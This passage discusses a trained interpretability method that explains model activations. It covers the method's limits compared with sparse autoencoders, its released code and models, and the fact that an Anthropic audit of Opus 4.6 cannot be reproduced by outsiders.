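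The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not accurate explanations, so the method may reconstruct activations well without recovering the concepts in them, as toy data showed SAEs can. However, the researchers report that the explanations became more informative during training. They also released their code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can test the method, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the audit of Opus 4.6 because it requires access to the model's activations.
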